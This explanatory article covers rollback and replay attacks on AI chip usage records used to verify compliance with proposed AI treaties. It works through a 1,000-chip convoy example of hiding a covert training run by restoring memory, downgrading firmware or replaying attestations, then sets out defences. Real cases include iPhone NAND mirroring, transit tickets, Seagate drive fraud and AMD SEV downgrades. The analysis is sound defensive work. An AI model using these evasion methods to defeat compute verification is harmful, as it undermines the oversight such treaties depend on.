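# Rollback and replay attacks on AI chip usage records, and the defences against them

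## What does an AI chip record about its own use, and how could the record be falsified?

A usage record is data that a chip, or the circuit board it sits on, stores about how often or how long the chip has run. AI chips are the processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), that train and run large AI models. A usage record could help show that an AI chip stayed off while no inspector was watching it, but only if whoever held the chip during that time could not falsify the record. In a rollback attack, the holder restores the chip's memory or software to an earlier state so that the use in between leaves no trace. In a replay attack, the holder presents an old but genuine message from the chip as if the chip had just produced it.

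### Why the chips travel

Proposals for international limits on AI development create the need for such a record. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP, the elementary calculations that make up training) and require monitoring of any cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 NVIDIA H100 GPUs. The political will for such a treaty does not exist yet, according to the paper. The notes on *Article V* in a parallel version of the draft explain that large data centres could stay where they are, under supervision, but owners of smaller groups of chips might have to move them to a larger site and use them remotely.

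Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals and found that only this draft treaty would gather chips into monitored sites. Chips would still have to travel under the other schemes, if only from the factory to their first site, and they name transport as a point where someone could acquire chips outside an agreement.

*Article VII* of the treaty text provides for continuous verification at declared sites by means such as inspectors, cameras, power measurements and mechanisms on the chips themselves. If those methods cannot give enough assurance, the operator must switch the hardware off, and inspectors or another approved mechanism must keep verifying that it stays off. These rules apply only at declared sites, which do not include lorries or customs warehouses. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a chain of custody for AI chips,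 a verifiable record of where each chip goes, who controls it and what it does. Paperwork at each handover can show where the chip is and who controls it, but a usage record might be able to show what the chip did between handovers.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) distinguishes a Prover, who tries to demonstrate compliance, from a Verifier, who examines the evidence. For chips in transit, the Prover is the host, the party that physically holds the chip and controls the computer around it. The Verifier checks the chip's claims at departure and at arrival. The host must prove a negative, that nothing ran, and the paper lists the uneven burden of proof for negative claims among the difficulties of verifying AI agreements.

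### What a chip can count

The simplest record is a count of power-ups. This may be enough if the verifier only wants to know whether a chip ran at all, since a chip that stayed in its crate should show no new power-ups. If the host has an innocent reason to start the chip, such as testing it after a rough journey, the verifier would need a count of operating hours to distinguish five minutes of work from fifteen days of it, since either could follow a single power-up.

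Clock cycles measure running time more finely. They are the ticks that pace a chip's work, and a modern GPU has more than a billion of them a second. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) chose them for a scheme in which a chip stops working once it has used up an allowance from a regulator. He chose cycles because they track usage time closely, every AI chip can count them, and a chip probably has several clocks whose readings it could compare to detect tampering. His example licence allows 10^15 cycles, or about 7.7 days at an assumed rate of 1.5 billion a second.

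A chip could also count the calculations it performs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of such mechanisms, ranks this as the most technically ambitious monitoring proposal. The count would help a verifier tell a large training run from light use, but a verifier who expects no use at all needs much less information.

Whatever unit the chip counts in, the count has to survive a loss of power. In the basic version of Petrie's scheme, the unused part of an allowance is lost when the chip powers down, because keeping it would require memory that keeps its contents without power and that outsiders cannot rewrite. A record of use during shipment needs the same kind of memory.

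### A real counter: seconds with the driver loaded

NVIDIA already ships something close to an hour meter for its GPUs. Software can monitor and control these GPUs through the company's management library, NVML. NVIDIA's *Change Log* lists, under driver branch 595, a new NVML function that returns the total number of seconds a GPU has had its driver loaded. (The driver is the software on the surrounding computer that operates the GPU.) The total is a single number, which the *NVML API Reference Guide* (2026) names "timeRun".

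The number comes from the "black box" object, or BBX, a set of operating data about the GPU. The BBX is stored in the InfoROM, which NVIDIA describes in the manual for its command-line tool as a small, persistent store of configuration and state data. From time to time the system "flushes" the black box, writing its data into the InfoROM. The black box predates the running total, since functions listed for branches 535 and 545 already report the time and duration of the latest flush.

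This count is sensible as a maintenance aid, but it has several weaknesses as evidence for a suspicious verifier. The first is that it measures how long the driver has been loaded rather than how much work the GPU has done. NVIDIA explains that on Linux the driver unloads when no program is using the GPU, unless the administrator has switched on a "persistence mode" that keeps it loaded. An idle GPU in persistence mode therefore adds seconds to the count without doing any work, and a GPU that has power adds none if the driver is not loaded. A rise in the count between departure and arrival would therefore be informative. An unchanged count is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the driver was not loaded, and only if nobody has altered the stored value.

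On alteration, NVIDIA's entries for the counter describe neither a signature over the value nor any protection against someone writing an earlier value back. NVIDIA may have safeguards that these entries leave out, so the cautious reading is that the counter has no documented protection, which is different from a finding that anyone can rewrite it. The documented check is a checksum. According to NVIDIA's *cuda.core.system.InforomInfo*, a page of programming documentation, the validation function reads the InfoROM from flash memory and verifies the checksums. A checksum is a short number computed from the data, and it catches accidental damage. It is no obstacle to an old copy, since a complete old copy includes the checksum that was correct when someone made it. (This is an inference from how checksums work in general, and not a test result for the InfoROM.)

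The GPU's maintenance data also includes counts of memory errors. An administrator can reset these counts with NVIDIA's command-line tool, but NVIDIA does not support clearing the lifetime totals on Ampere and later GPUs. An attacker might still be able to restore an old total by another route, depending on where the memory that stores it is located.

### Where the record sits, and what guards it

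Non-volatile memory, such as the flash in phones and memory sticks, keeps its contents without power. On-chip memory is part of the same piece of silicon as the processor, so altering it without going through the chip's own controls requires an attacker to get inside the package and work on microscopic structures. Off-chip memory is a separate component on the circuit board, connected to the processor by wires that the host can reach. Petrie warns that outsiders can usually write to standard flash easily. NVIDIA calls the InfoROM "on-board memory", and its software reads the contents from flash. This suggests off-chip storage, but that is also an inference from the wording.

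In a state restoration attack, the host saves the contents of this non-volatile memory and writes them back later, which erases the record of anything that happened in between. People have reset the running hours of used hard drives to similar effect. Adding a digital signature to the record does not help much. A signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can check with a matching public key, so it prevents the host from inventing a value. But the old record also has a valid signature, so the host can still restore it. Petrie makes this point about records of used licences.

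Storage that cannot be returned to an earlier state helps prevent rollback. An eFuse, for example, is an on-chip bit that the chip can change from 0 to 1 but not back. Designers can use eFuses or other means to build a monotonic counter, which software can raise but not lower or reset. If the chip stores the record in such a counter, or checks the record against one, an old copy can no longer pass as the current state.

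Firmware, the low-level software that runs on the chip, usually does the counting. Manufacturers sign their firmware, and the root of trust, the small part of a chip that starts first and holds the chip's own signing keys, checks the signature before anything else runs. This stops a host from loading firmware it wrote itself, but the host can still downgrade the firmware by loading an older version that the manufacturer once signed and that perhaps never counted anything. "Rollback attack" is the common name for both state restoration and firmware downgrade. To guard against downgrades, a chip can store a rollback index, the minimum firmware version it will accept, and refuse anything older at start-up. Nvidia says some of its current GPUs, including the H100, have this kind of protection.

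Finally, the verifier needs a way to get the record out of the chip without having to trust the host's computer. The chip can provide an attestation, which is a statement about its identity, firmware and state, signed with a key held in the chip. The signature ties the statement to that particular chip, but it remains valid for as long as the key does, so the host could mount a replay attack by presenting last month's attestation as a current one. To prevent this, the verifier sends a nonce, an unpredictable number used only once, with each request. The chip includes the nonce in what it signs, so the verifier knows that the chip signed the attestation after the request.

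### The host's means and limits

The host in transit is hard to defend against. It has the chips for weeks with no inspector present, and it controls the computers around them, including their power and drivers. It employs skilled engineers and may be a state. The notes on *Article V* consider competent state actors who may try to break the mechanisms on a chip but who would face major consequences if another party caught them. The notes adopt an earlier estimate that mechanisms that could withstand such an opponent would take two to five years to develop, with less secure options available within months.

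The host must make thousands of chips look unused, and a handful of botched chips could expose the entire operation. Petrie argues that designers should worry most about attacks that an adversary can apply cheaply to thousands of chips, since delicate hardware modifications and expensive equipment put an attack beyond many actors. A well-funded laboratory might open a single chip and alter its fuses, but doing this to a whole shipment in three weeks, without visible damage, would be much harder. Copying memory, loading old firmware and storing old messages all suit the host well, since engineers can work out the method once and then repeat it across the shipment.

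The model also assumes that the host lacks the manufacturer's signing key and cannot extract the keys inside the chips. With the manufacturer's key, the host could sign firmware that reports any usage it chooses. Rollback and replay attacks involve records that were accurate when the chip made them, so the model does not cover a host who tampers with the meter's wiring to keep use from registering. Petrie lists that attack too and considers it difficult to prevent in general.

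### One thousand accelerators

To compare the attacks, suppose a convoy takes 1,000 AI accelerators from site A to site B, arriving 20 days later. Each chip's usage record reads 8,000 hours at departure. The verifier suspects that the host stopped on the way, connected the chips in an undeclared building and ran them for 15 days. If so, each record should have risen by 360 hours, to 8,360.

If the 1,000 accelerators in the example are H100s, they could reach the draft treaty's prohibited level of 10^24 FLOP in just under 12 days and perform about 1.3 × 10^24 in 15. This estimate scales up a calculation in the notes on *Article V*, in which 16 H100s, at 8-bit precision and half their peak speed, need 7.3 days to perform 10^22 FLOP. It assumes that the 1,000 chips work together at the same efficiency. Satellites might well miss the building, since Koopmanschap and Barten put the lower limit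 of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, ten times the size of this shipment.

The host has three ways to make the chips look unused.

In state restoration, the host copies the non-volatile memory that holds each record before the run, when each record reads 8,000 hours. After the run, the host writes the copies back, which erases the 360 hours from the records.

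In a firmware downgrade, the host loads an older signed firmware version that does not count hours of use, and runs the chips on it for 15 days. When the host then reinstalls the current version, the record is still at 8,000 hours.

In a replay attack, the host obtains and saves a signed attestation from each chip before the run, when the chip's record stands at 8,000 hours. At site B, the host gives the verifier these old attestations instead of new ones, and every signature is valid.

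## How can an old copy of the record be put back?

State restoration takes no skill in cryptography. For one of the 1,000 accelerators in the example, the attack goes as follows.

1. At site A the chip's record reads 8,000 hours. The firmware has signed the record with a key held in the chip and has written the record and its signature to non-volatile memory.
2. Once the convoy has left, the host copies the entire contents of that memory to a computer.
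3. The host runs the chip for 15 days. The firmware counts correctly and keeps replacing the stored record with a newer signed one. By the end the record reads 8,360 hours.
4. The host switches the chip off and writes the saved copy back.
5. At site B the chip starts, reads 8,000 hours from its memory, finds a valid signature and carries on counting from there.

The chip worked correctly. The firmware counted every hour and the signature at site B is genuine, but the host has overwritten the memory that held the only evidence of the extra 360 hours. The host does not need to know which bytes hold the record, because it can copy and restore the whole memory. Doing so also overwrites other data that might have revealed the run, such as an error log.

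### Why signing and encryption do not help

Signing and encrypting the record do not stop the host from putting back an old copy. The old copy's signature is still valid, and the host can copy the encrypted bytes without being able to read them. When it later puts those bytes back, the chip decrypts them as usual.

Putting more information in the record does not by itself stop state restoration. A serial number would stop the host from copying an unused chip's record into a used chip, but in state restoration the old copy comes from the same chip. The date of the last update would not help much either, because a chip that really stayed in its crate would also have a record last updated at site A. Giving each new record a higher number than the last would not help if everything else the chip stores is in the same memory, because after the old copy is restored the chip has no newer number to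 compare it with. The chip has to keep the latest number outside that memory, in a monotonic counter.

Petrie encountered this problem in his 2024 design for licensing AI chips. Each licence has an ID number, and the chip records the numbers of used licences so it can refuse them later. If the host can erase that record, it can reuse one licence indefinitely. Petrie notes that signing the record would not stop someone from reloading a past state into the memory. He calls this a replay attack, although the host is restoring memory, not presenting an old message. With his example licence, a host could run a chip for 7.7 days, restore the memory from before the licence was used, and run the chip for another 7.7 days. That would cover the 15-day run in the convoy example.

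One of his remedies avoids stored records by making the chip get new permission from the regulator every time it starts. This could work for licences, because the regulator only has to decide whether the chip may run from now on. But a usage record covers past activity, and during shipment there may be nobody trustworthy for the chip to report to, so the chip has to store the record itself.

### Restoring memory while the chip is off

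It matters a good deal whether the chip is running when the host writes the old copy back. *Rollbaccine* (Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) makes this distinction for cloud computing. It covers programs that run inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that shields a customer's program from the company that owns the machine. The environment protects the program's working memory but not the disk. The paper defines a rollback attack as one that changes what the program reads from disk so that it reflects only "a prefix of prior operations". The program then sees the disk as it stood at some earlier point.

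In an online attack, the host restores the disk while the program is running. The program can detect this if it keeps a summary of the latest data in working memory and compares what it reads from disk with the summary. An AI chip could do the same with its hour count. For example, a running chip with 8,200 hours in working memory would detect a mismatch if it read 8,000 from flash.

In an offline attack, the host crashes the program, which wipes its working memory, and then restores an old copy of the disk. Chu and colleagues point out that the restarting program cannot distinguish this from an ordinary crash. In both cases it starts with an empty working memory and valid data on the disk. Storing the summary on the disk does not solve the problem, because the attacker can roll back the data and the summary together.

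Their attacker is also fairly weak, though still strong enough for an offline attack. It can crash machines and corrupt data going to and from the disk, but it cannot break the encryption or physically attack the processor.

The offline attack is even easier when a chip is in transit. The cloud attacker has to cause a crash, and a series of unexplained crashes might look suspicious. People expect a chip to lose power during shipping, so a restart at site B doesn't look suspicious.

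Chu and colleagues also separate detecting a rollback from recovering after one. A program that only detects the attack will never run on stale data, but it may be unable to continue because its recent data is gone. A program that resists the attack recovers enough of the lost data to continue. Their own system resists rollback by copying disk writes to other machines, but a chip in a lorry probably has no other machines to copy to. For a usage record, detection alone would provide much of what the verifier needs. If the chip can show that someone restored its memory, the verifier does not need to know whether the missing time came to 360 hours or 340.

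### Spent passcode attempts on an iPhone

*Rollbaccine* illustrates the offline attack with a program that allows ten guesses at a password and keeps the count on disk. An attacker can get unlimited guesses by crashing the program and restoring the disk. A researcher at the University of Cambridge had done much the same to a real phone nine years earlier.

Skorobogatov (2016), in *The bumpy road towards iPhone 5c NAND mirroring*, showed that NAND mirroring works on the iPhone 5c. The technique, named after the type of flash memory involved, copies the phone's memory and restores it after each round of passcode guesses. Several experts had suggested it for the iPhone 5c that the FBI recovered from a terrorist suspect in December 2015 and could not unlock, but the FBI's director, James Comey, told reporters in March 2016 that it "doesn't work".

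The iPhone 5c imposes a short delay after five wrong passcodes in a row. The delays grow to an hour, and the owner can set the phone to erase its data after ten failures. An attacker cannot avoid these limits by copying the encrypted data to a faster computer, because each guess has to be combined with a secret key built into the phone's main processor. But the phone stores the count of failed attempts in flash memory, which is a separate chip on the circuit board.

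Skorobogatov removed the flash chip, fitted it with a connector and worked out Apple's undocumented communication protocol by recording the signals. Copying all 8 gigabytes took about 80 minutes. He then put the chip back, entered six wrong passcodes, switched the phone off and restored the flash from the backup, which gave him a fresh set of attempts. Each cycle took about 90 seconds, so trying all 10,000 four-digit passcodes would take about 40 hours. Restoring was much quicker than copying because only a few hundred 16-kilobyte blocks had changed, according to *iPhone 5c NAND mirroring attack*, a later poster by Skorobogatov and Kuhn on the same work.

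He also tried to make a working clone of the flash chip. With the first clones, the phone would not show its start-up logo, because it was using hidden pages of memory, which it reached with commands concealed in slower traffic. Once he had copied those pages too, the clone worked. With several clones, he could restore one while using another, which cut each cycle to 45 seconds and the maximum time to find a four-digit passcode to about 20 hours. A six-digit passcode would take about three months. The parts cost less than 100 dollars.

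Apple had therefore added some obstacles, which delayed Skorobogatov until he understood them. He considered most of them closer to "security-through-obscurity" than to properly planned protection. One countermeasure he suggests is a challenge-response check between the processor and the memory, to keep outsiders from using the memory at all.

In one respect the host of an AI chip has an easier job than he did. A full search for a four-digit passcode takes up to 1,667 restorations, enough to wear out flash that may already have had heavy use. Hiding a 15-day run takes one restoration per chip. If each took a minute, as on the phone, a single workstation could restore all 1,000 chips in about 17 hours. (This is a rough estimate, and it leaves out the time needed to reach the memory.)

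Reaching the memory could be the harder part. Skorobogatov had to remove a flash chip held down by solder and strong epoxy, and he warns that this can damage both the chip and the board. His work also didn't have to pass an inspection afterwards. A host who did this to 1,000 boards would probably ruin some of them and leave marks on others. A host who could write to the memory through software or through contacts already on the board would avoid most of this difficulty. A designer therefore needs to know every way to write to the memory, including those meant for repair and testing.

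### Transit tickets and their unused one-way bits

In September 2012 two security researchers, Corey Benninger and Max Sobell, showed a conference in Amsterdam how to ride the San Francisco and New Jersey transit systems repeatedly on one ticket. The tickets were disposable cards with a radio chip, the Mifare Ultralight, that stored the number of rides left. Computerworld's *Android NFC hack enables travelers to ride US subways for free* reports that the researchers' phone app saved the data from a card with, for example, ten rides on it. When the rides had run out, the app wrote the saved data back and the card had ten rides again. Benninger said he had written the app in one night and was not a programmer.

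This is the simplest form of state restoration, involving no soldering and no unknown protocol. The ticket chip already contained a defence. Some of its bits could be turned on but never off again, so a transit company could have used them to mark each ride as spent, like punching a hole in a paper ticket. Infosecurity Magazine's *US disposable subway fare cards could be used ‘endlessly’* quotes the researchers as saying that both transit systems left these bits unchanged. The gates checked only the rewritable data, and the cards had no connection to a central server that could have detected one ticket making too many journeys.

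The researchers thought the problem could be fixed fairly easily, either with a more secure chip or by changing the transit companies' systems to turn the bits on. They had told San Francisco in December 2011, and as far as they knew, both systems were still vulnerable nine months later. Newer tickets can offer better protection. *Inside the tiny chip that powers Montreal subway tickets* (2024) describes an Ultralight chip with three 24-bit counters that can only go up, each to more than 16 million.

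A transit ticket is a much simpler device than an AI chip, and its attacker needs only a phone, but the same mistake could happen on a chip. An AI chip may well have one-way storage for another purpose, such as blocking old firmware. That storage protects the usage record only if the firmware updates it as the chip runs and the verifier's check depends on it.

### Used hard drives sold as new

The closest parallel to a false usage record comes from the trade in used hard drives, where sellers wiped the running hours from thousands of dollars' worth of stock every month. Hard drives report their operating hours through a standard set of self-monitoring values called SMART. Some Seagate drives also keep a log called FARM (Field Accessible Reliability Metrics). In their presentation *Introduction to HDD Field Accessible Reliability Metrics*, Seagate employees Burnett and Shumway (2021) describe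 FARM as a tool for managing fleets of drives and predicting failures. It also became a defence against fraud, though they do not present it as one.

In January 2025 a customer of a German online retailer bought two Seagate server drives as new. The SMART values looked normal, but a few days later he ran a more detailed query, and the FARM log showed 10,000 hours of use on one drive and 15,000 on the other. He ordered replacements from a different dealer, and these had run for 22,000 hours. Heise, a German technology site, reported in *Used Seagate hard disks in circulation as new goods* that Seagate had confirmed that SMART values can be reset and that the FARM figures were probably correct.

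Other buyers then checked their own drives. Heise's *Fraud with Seagate hard disks* reported that about 50 had written in, and its later *Hard disk fraud* reported more than 250. The total is unknown, because these counts include only people who noticed the problem and wrote to Heise. In another Heise report, the hidden running times sent in by readers ranged from 15,000 to 50,000 hours and averaged more than 25,000, or nearly three years of continuous operation. Heise suspected that many of the drives came from Chinese data centres that had used them for Chia, a cryptocurrency that requires large amounts of storage.

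For a while the FARM log was the best test. Heise wrote in one report that the fraudsters could not reset the FARM values "(yet?)". Then Heise's *Even more sophisticated* reported that fraudsters had also changed the operating hours in the FARM log on some drives, at first 20-terabyte models. Comparing the two logs no longer exposed these drives, but a more obscure FARM entry still did. It recorded the running time of the drive's individual read/write heads, which the fraudsters had not changed.

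Seagate explained that FARM draws its data from several internal logs, which someone with enough knowledge can clear. Heise reports that Seagate itself resets both SMART and FARM on used drives that it refurbishes and labels as refurbished. Nobody has shown that the fraudsters used Seagate's method, but a manufacturer that can reset a usage record runs the risk that others will learn how to do it.

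Two other reports are hard to reconcile with the discovery of altered FARM logs. One, about a later delivery of drives with almost 20,000 hours of use, says the fraudsters had apparently not yet managed to delete the extra data. Heise does not explain the discrepancy. Perhaps altered FARM logs remained rare compared with simple SMART resets.

The other, Heise's *"End-to-end fraud" with hard drives*, describes a raid near Kuala Lumpur in May 2025. Malaysian officials and Seagate's security staff found six men in a storage room with equipment for resetting SMART values. They seized almost 700 Seagate drives and also found drives made by Western Digital and Toshiba. The workers cleaned, relabelled and repackaged the drives, and the operation sold them through two large online marketplaces, taking in thousands of US dollars a month. The investigation started because a sales manager noticed suspiciously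 low prices, not because of either log.

The raid suggests that falsifying usage records doesn't require a laboratory, since six people on a low hourly wage could do it to hundreds of devices once someone had given them the equipment. A host with 1,000 AI chips might likewise leave the routine work to ordinary technicians.

### When a second record helps

The FARM log exposed the first wave of fraud because it was harder to rewrite than the SMART values, and it became much less useful once someone learned to rewrite it too. A second record helps only to the extent that it is harder to falsify than the first. Keeping two copies of an AI chip's hour count in the same flash memory would add no protection against state restoration, since the host would save and restore both together. If the second copy were in a different component, the host would also have to gain access to that component and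 restore both copies to the same moment. This may be only a small improvement if the same tool can write to both.

A record that somebody else keeps can be much harder to change. Some of the fraudsters gave used drives the serial numbers of newer ones, so that Seagate's warranty check showed several years of cover. Heise's *Ironwolf also affected* reports that a Seagate support employee still identified one such drive as a fake. The person asking was in Europe, but Seagate's records, which the fraudsters could not change, showed that the drive with that serial number had first gone to a customer in the United States.

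The verifier of an AI chip also has an outside record, the reading taken at site A. Buyers of the used drives had no such record, and a new drive should show about zero hours, so sellers could reset the count and pass them off as new. If the host reset an AI chip's record to zero, the verifier would immediately see that 8,000 hours were missing.

A signature can guard against resetting a value but not against restoring a saved copy, even though both make hours of use disappear. The iPhone and transit ticket cases involved restoring a saved copy, while the hard drives, as far as the reports describe them, were reset. The hard drive cases show how readily people will falsify a usage record for money, but they do not test what signing the record would add.

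The departure reading also limits which old copy the host can use. A copy from a month earlier might show 7,500 hours, and the verifier would notice that the count had gone down. The host needs a copy from the time of departure, before the hidden run begins, so that the false record matches the reading the verifier noted at site A.

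## Can older firmware hide use, and how do minimum version numbers prevent it?

The host in the convoy example can hide the 15-day run without touching the usage record, by loading older signed firmware (version 3) that does not count hours and then reinstalling the current version (version 4). At site B, the chip has current firmware and the record it wrote itself at site A. A monotonic counter would not have helped, because only the firmware raises it and version 3 never does. Version 3 may need an older driver on the surrounding computer, but the host can install one because it controls that computer too.

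Old firmware passes the signature check because a signature shows who approved a file, and that does not change when the manufacturer releases a newer version. NVIDIA's *Ratcheting*, part of the documentation for its automotive chips, gives this as the reason for a separate version check.

If a chip gained its usage record through a firmware update, it would have an older signed version that does not count use. Petrie proposed delivering his licensing scheme through an update because it could reach chips that customers already own, perhaps within a year. He lists running older signed firmware among the attacks on the scheme. An old release that does count use can also help the host if it has a security flaw, because the host could exploit the flaw to run its own code, which need not count anything.

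A designer could avoid part of the problem by counting use in circuits, or in start-up code that no update can replace. Start-up code would suit a count of power-ups, since it runs at every one. Hours of use are harder to count, because something has to keep counting after the start-up code has finished.

### The minimum version number

To block old releases, the manufacturer gives each release a version number, v, and the chip stores the lowest version number it will accept, m, called its rollback index. Each time the chip starts, it goes through four steps.

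1. Check the manufacturer's signature on the firmware, including its version number. If the signature is invalid, stop.
2. Compare v with m. If v is lower than m, stop.
3. Start the firmware.
4. If the firmware has started successfully and v is higher than m, raise m to v.

This is what happens to versions 3, 4 and 5 at different values of m:

| Stored minimum m | Version 3 (does not count) | Version 4 (counts) | Version 5 (counts) |
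|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | starts | starts | starts |
| 4 | refused | starts | starts |
| 5 | refused | refused | starts |

Suppose a chip leaves the factory with firmware version 3 and a minimum version of m = 3. The owner installs version 4, which starts successfully, and the chip raises m to 4. If the host later tries to load version 3, the chip refuses because 3 is lower than 4. If the manufacturer then releases version 5 to fix a security flaw in version 4, installing it raises m to 5, and the chip refuses version 4 too.

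Suppose step 4 never happens, perhaps because the owner had to switch it on and did not. The chip runs version 4 and looks up to date, but m is still 3. If the host loads version 3, the chip accepts it because 3 is not lower than m, and the attack works as it would on a chip with no rollback protection.

The firmware's signature has to cover the version number, or the host could relabel version 3 as version 4. The chip also has to store the minimum version number, m, where the host cannot restore an old value, for example in eFuses. Otherwise the host could set m back to 3 and then load version 3.

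The version check needs to be in the loader, which runs before the firmware. NVIDIA distinguishes this check from one that the firmware performs on itself. A self-check works only if the old release contains it. If version 3 predates rollback protection, it will start without comparing anything.

### How phones, cars and a games console do it

Android's *Use Verified Boot* explains that an attacker with temporary control of a phone could install an older, more vulnerable version of Android and use its flaws to gain permanent control. The compatibility rules in Android's *Device Integrity* therefore require rollback protection.

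Different parts of the software can have different version numbers, so the phone stores several minimums and starts only if every number meets its minimum. Many phones also hold two copies of the system, in "slots" A and B, so that they can fall back on the old copy if an update fails. In an example from Android's Verified Boot documentation, slot A has the numbers 42 and 101 and slot B has 43 and 103. If the phone raised its minimums to 43 and 103 as soon as it first tried slot B, it could no longer fall back on slot A. The documentation therefore recommends raising them only after the phone has marked the new slot as successful, which can mean waiting until the next restart.

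Two details of the phone design would cause trouble on an AI chip. First, the rollback index defaults to 0 if the manufacturer does not set it for a release, and if every release has the number 0, the check never blocks older firmware. Second, the owner can unlock the phone by confirming the choice on the device itself. Unlocking erases the user's data and resets the stored minimums to zero, and the phone then accepts firmware that fails the rollback check. This is reasonable for a phone, where the protection is meant to benefit the owner. But when AI chips are in transit, the verifier does not trust the person holding the device, so a similar unlocking procedure would defeat the protection.

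NVIDIA calls rollback protection "ratcheting". Its automotive chips set the minimum version for NVIDIA's own software by adding the values of two sets of fuses. NVIDIA burns one set on its production line, and no software can change it afterwards. The company that builds the chip into its product can raise the other set's value in the field, but the start-up software does this only if that company has first burned an "opt-in" fuse. NVIDIA notes that this opt-in check is "software enforced only". NVIDIA's *Version Control and Anti-Rollback*, a contents page last updated in August 2026, still lists the opt-in fuse.

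NVIDIA's *Rollback Protection* describes a similar arrangement for the Jetson series of small computers and gives an example of an attempted downgrade. The user labels one of the start-up programs version 3 and installs it, then replaces it with a version 1. At the next start, the computer reports that it expected version 3 and found version 1, then stops.

The processor does not have enough fuses to store a minimum for every program, so most of the minimums are in a configuration file, and the fuses store the minimum version of that file. Raising the fuse value is off by default until the owner burns an opt-in fuse. A Jetson whose owner never opted in would therefore pass NVIDIA's test, but it might still accept an old program if someone reinstalled the matching old configuration file with it. (NVIDIA does not describe this case, but it follows from the rule.)

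The Nintendo Switch, a games console that also uses an NVIDIA chip, raises its minimum version earlier in the process. According to *Fuses*, a page on the Switchbrew wiki, each version of the system software requires a set number of burnt fuses. The number was 1 for the first version and had reached 11 by version 9.0.0 in 2019. If the console finds too many burnt fuses, it stops. If it finds too few, it burns the missing ones and restarts. The minimum therefore rises before the new system has run, so the owner has no period in which both versions work, but a console with a faulty update has no earlier version to return to.

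The Switch fuse counts also show that a new release does not always raise the minimum. The expected number of burnt fuses is 9 for every version from 7.0.0 to 8.0.1, so the fuse check does not stop an owner from moving back and forth among them. If an AI chip's manufacturer added usage counting in a release like 8.0.1 without raising the number, the check would not stop an owner from going back to the release before it. Non-retail consoles are even less restricted, because their expected number is just 1 for every version from 3.0.0 to 9.0.1. A verifier would want to know whether any of the 1,000 accelerators are development units with similar exemptions.

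The Switch makes this check in its first bootloader, which runs after the code built permanently into the chip. A flaw in that permanent code could let an attacker take control before the console checks the fuses. Switchbrew describes one such flaw in the console's USB recovery mode. A later batch of consoles fixes it with a patch burned into fuses.

### What a downgrade did to AMD's attestation

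The danger of having no minimum firmware version became clear on AMD's server processors. Their Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV) feature encrypts a cloud customer's programs in memory so that the company running the server cannot read them. A small security processor inside the main one manages the keys and produces an attestation, which the customer checks before sending any secrets.

Buhren, Werling and Seifert (2019), in *Insecure Until Proven Updated*, examined the Naples series of AMD's Epyc processors. Some versions of the security processor's firmware had a signature-checking flaw, which the researchers used to load their own code. AMD had already fixed the flaw in newer versions, but the processor had no rollback protection. It accepted any version with AMD's signature, so the researchers could put a flawed version back on an updated machine. On some motherboards, an attacker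 could do this remotely through the normal update mechanism.

They then read the private attestation keys out of three processors. Someone with such a key can pose as a genuine AMD machine with SEV switched on, even if the real machine has no SEV. Reinstalling the corrected firmware does not help, because the key depends only on a secret in the processor's fuses and stays valid for the processor's life. Customers could require a minimum version of SEV's software interface, but the firmware enforced that requirement, so an attacker who had altered the firmware could claim any version.

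A host who could do this to an AI chip would not need to run version 3 for 15 days, because a few minutes might be enough to extract the key. The host could then let the chip count all 360 extra hours and forge an attestation at site B that reports 8,000 hours and includes the verifier's nonce and a valid signature. The convoy's threat model assumes that the host cannot extract keys from the chips, but a downgrade could make that assumption false.

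An attacker with a key from one machine anywhere in the world can deceive a cloud customer who accepts any genuine AMD processor. Deceiving the verifier at site B is harder, because it expects 1,000 particular chips and the host would need all 1,000 keys. But if the extraction method works through firmware, the host can repeat it across a shipment.

AMD could not update the start-up code inside these processors, but it could use fuses to switch them to a new firmware-signing key, which would make them reject all the old releases at once. Buhren and colleagues looked at ten firmware files from five motherboard makers and found no sign that AMD had done this. Even a new signing key would not invalidate attestation keys that someone had already extracted.

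Their own proposal was to make the attestation key depend on the firmware version. The processor would calculate it in three stages:

1. first secret = KDF(version of the security processor's operating system, fuse secret)
2. second secret = KDF(version of the SEV firmware, first secret)
3. attestation key = KDF(second secret)

A key derivation function (KDF) combines a secret with other data to produce a new secret, and nobody can feasibly reverse the calculation. The start-up code would perform the first stage and then block access to the fuse secret. A flawed old operating system would therefore receive only a secret based on its own version number and could not work out a newer version's key. AMD could stop issuing certificates for versions with known flaws, so customers would reject keys extracted from them.

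This would protect the attestation from forgery, but it would not catch the host who runs version 3 for 15 days and never uses it to sign anything. By the time the chips reach site B, the host has restored version 4, which has the correct key and signs a true statement that the record reads 8,000 hours. The chip still needs a minimum version number to keep version 3 from running in between.

AMD's later version of the technology, SEV-SNP, includes one. The Linux kernel documentation's *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation* describes a command that "commits" the installed firmware, after which the processor will not go back to a previously committed version. The machine's operator has to give this command, so installing an update does not by itself rule out a return to the old version.

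### Old components under a current system

Rollback protection covers only the software whose version the chip or computer checks against a minimum version number. Windows has had this problem twice in recent years. In 2023, malware called BlackLotus got past Secure Boot, which checks start-up software, by replacing the Windows boot manager with an older version that had a known flaw. SafeBreach's *Windows Downdate* (2024) reports that this worked on fully updated Windows 11 machines.

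Microsoft then strengthened Secure Boot against downgrades. Alon Leviev, a researcher at the security company SafeBreach, found that it had not done the same for the rest of Windows. He took over the Windows Update process and used it to install old versions of critical components, which brought back flaws that Microsoft had already fixed. SC Media's *Windows Downdate attack totally undermines Windows security; fix not yet ready* reported that a simple edit to the Windows settings database could corrupt the update process. At the time, Microsoft offered steps to reduce the risk but had no patch.

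Leviev concluded that "fully patched" had become a meaningless term on Windows. A verifier should be similarly wary of a single version number for a whole AI chip. The chip and its board may run several pieces of firmware, and if the hour count depends on more than one of them, each needs its own minimum version. A version label supplied by ordinary software on the host's computer is very weak evidence of which firmware is running.

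### Why manufacturers put off raising the minimum

Raising the minimum version number m is meant to stop owners from going back to older firmware, but they sometimes have good reasons to do so. An update can fail halfway. New firmware can also have a fault that appears only after a week of heavy use, and an operator with thousands of expensive chips will want the old version available until the new one has proved reliable.

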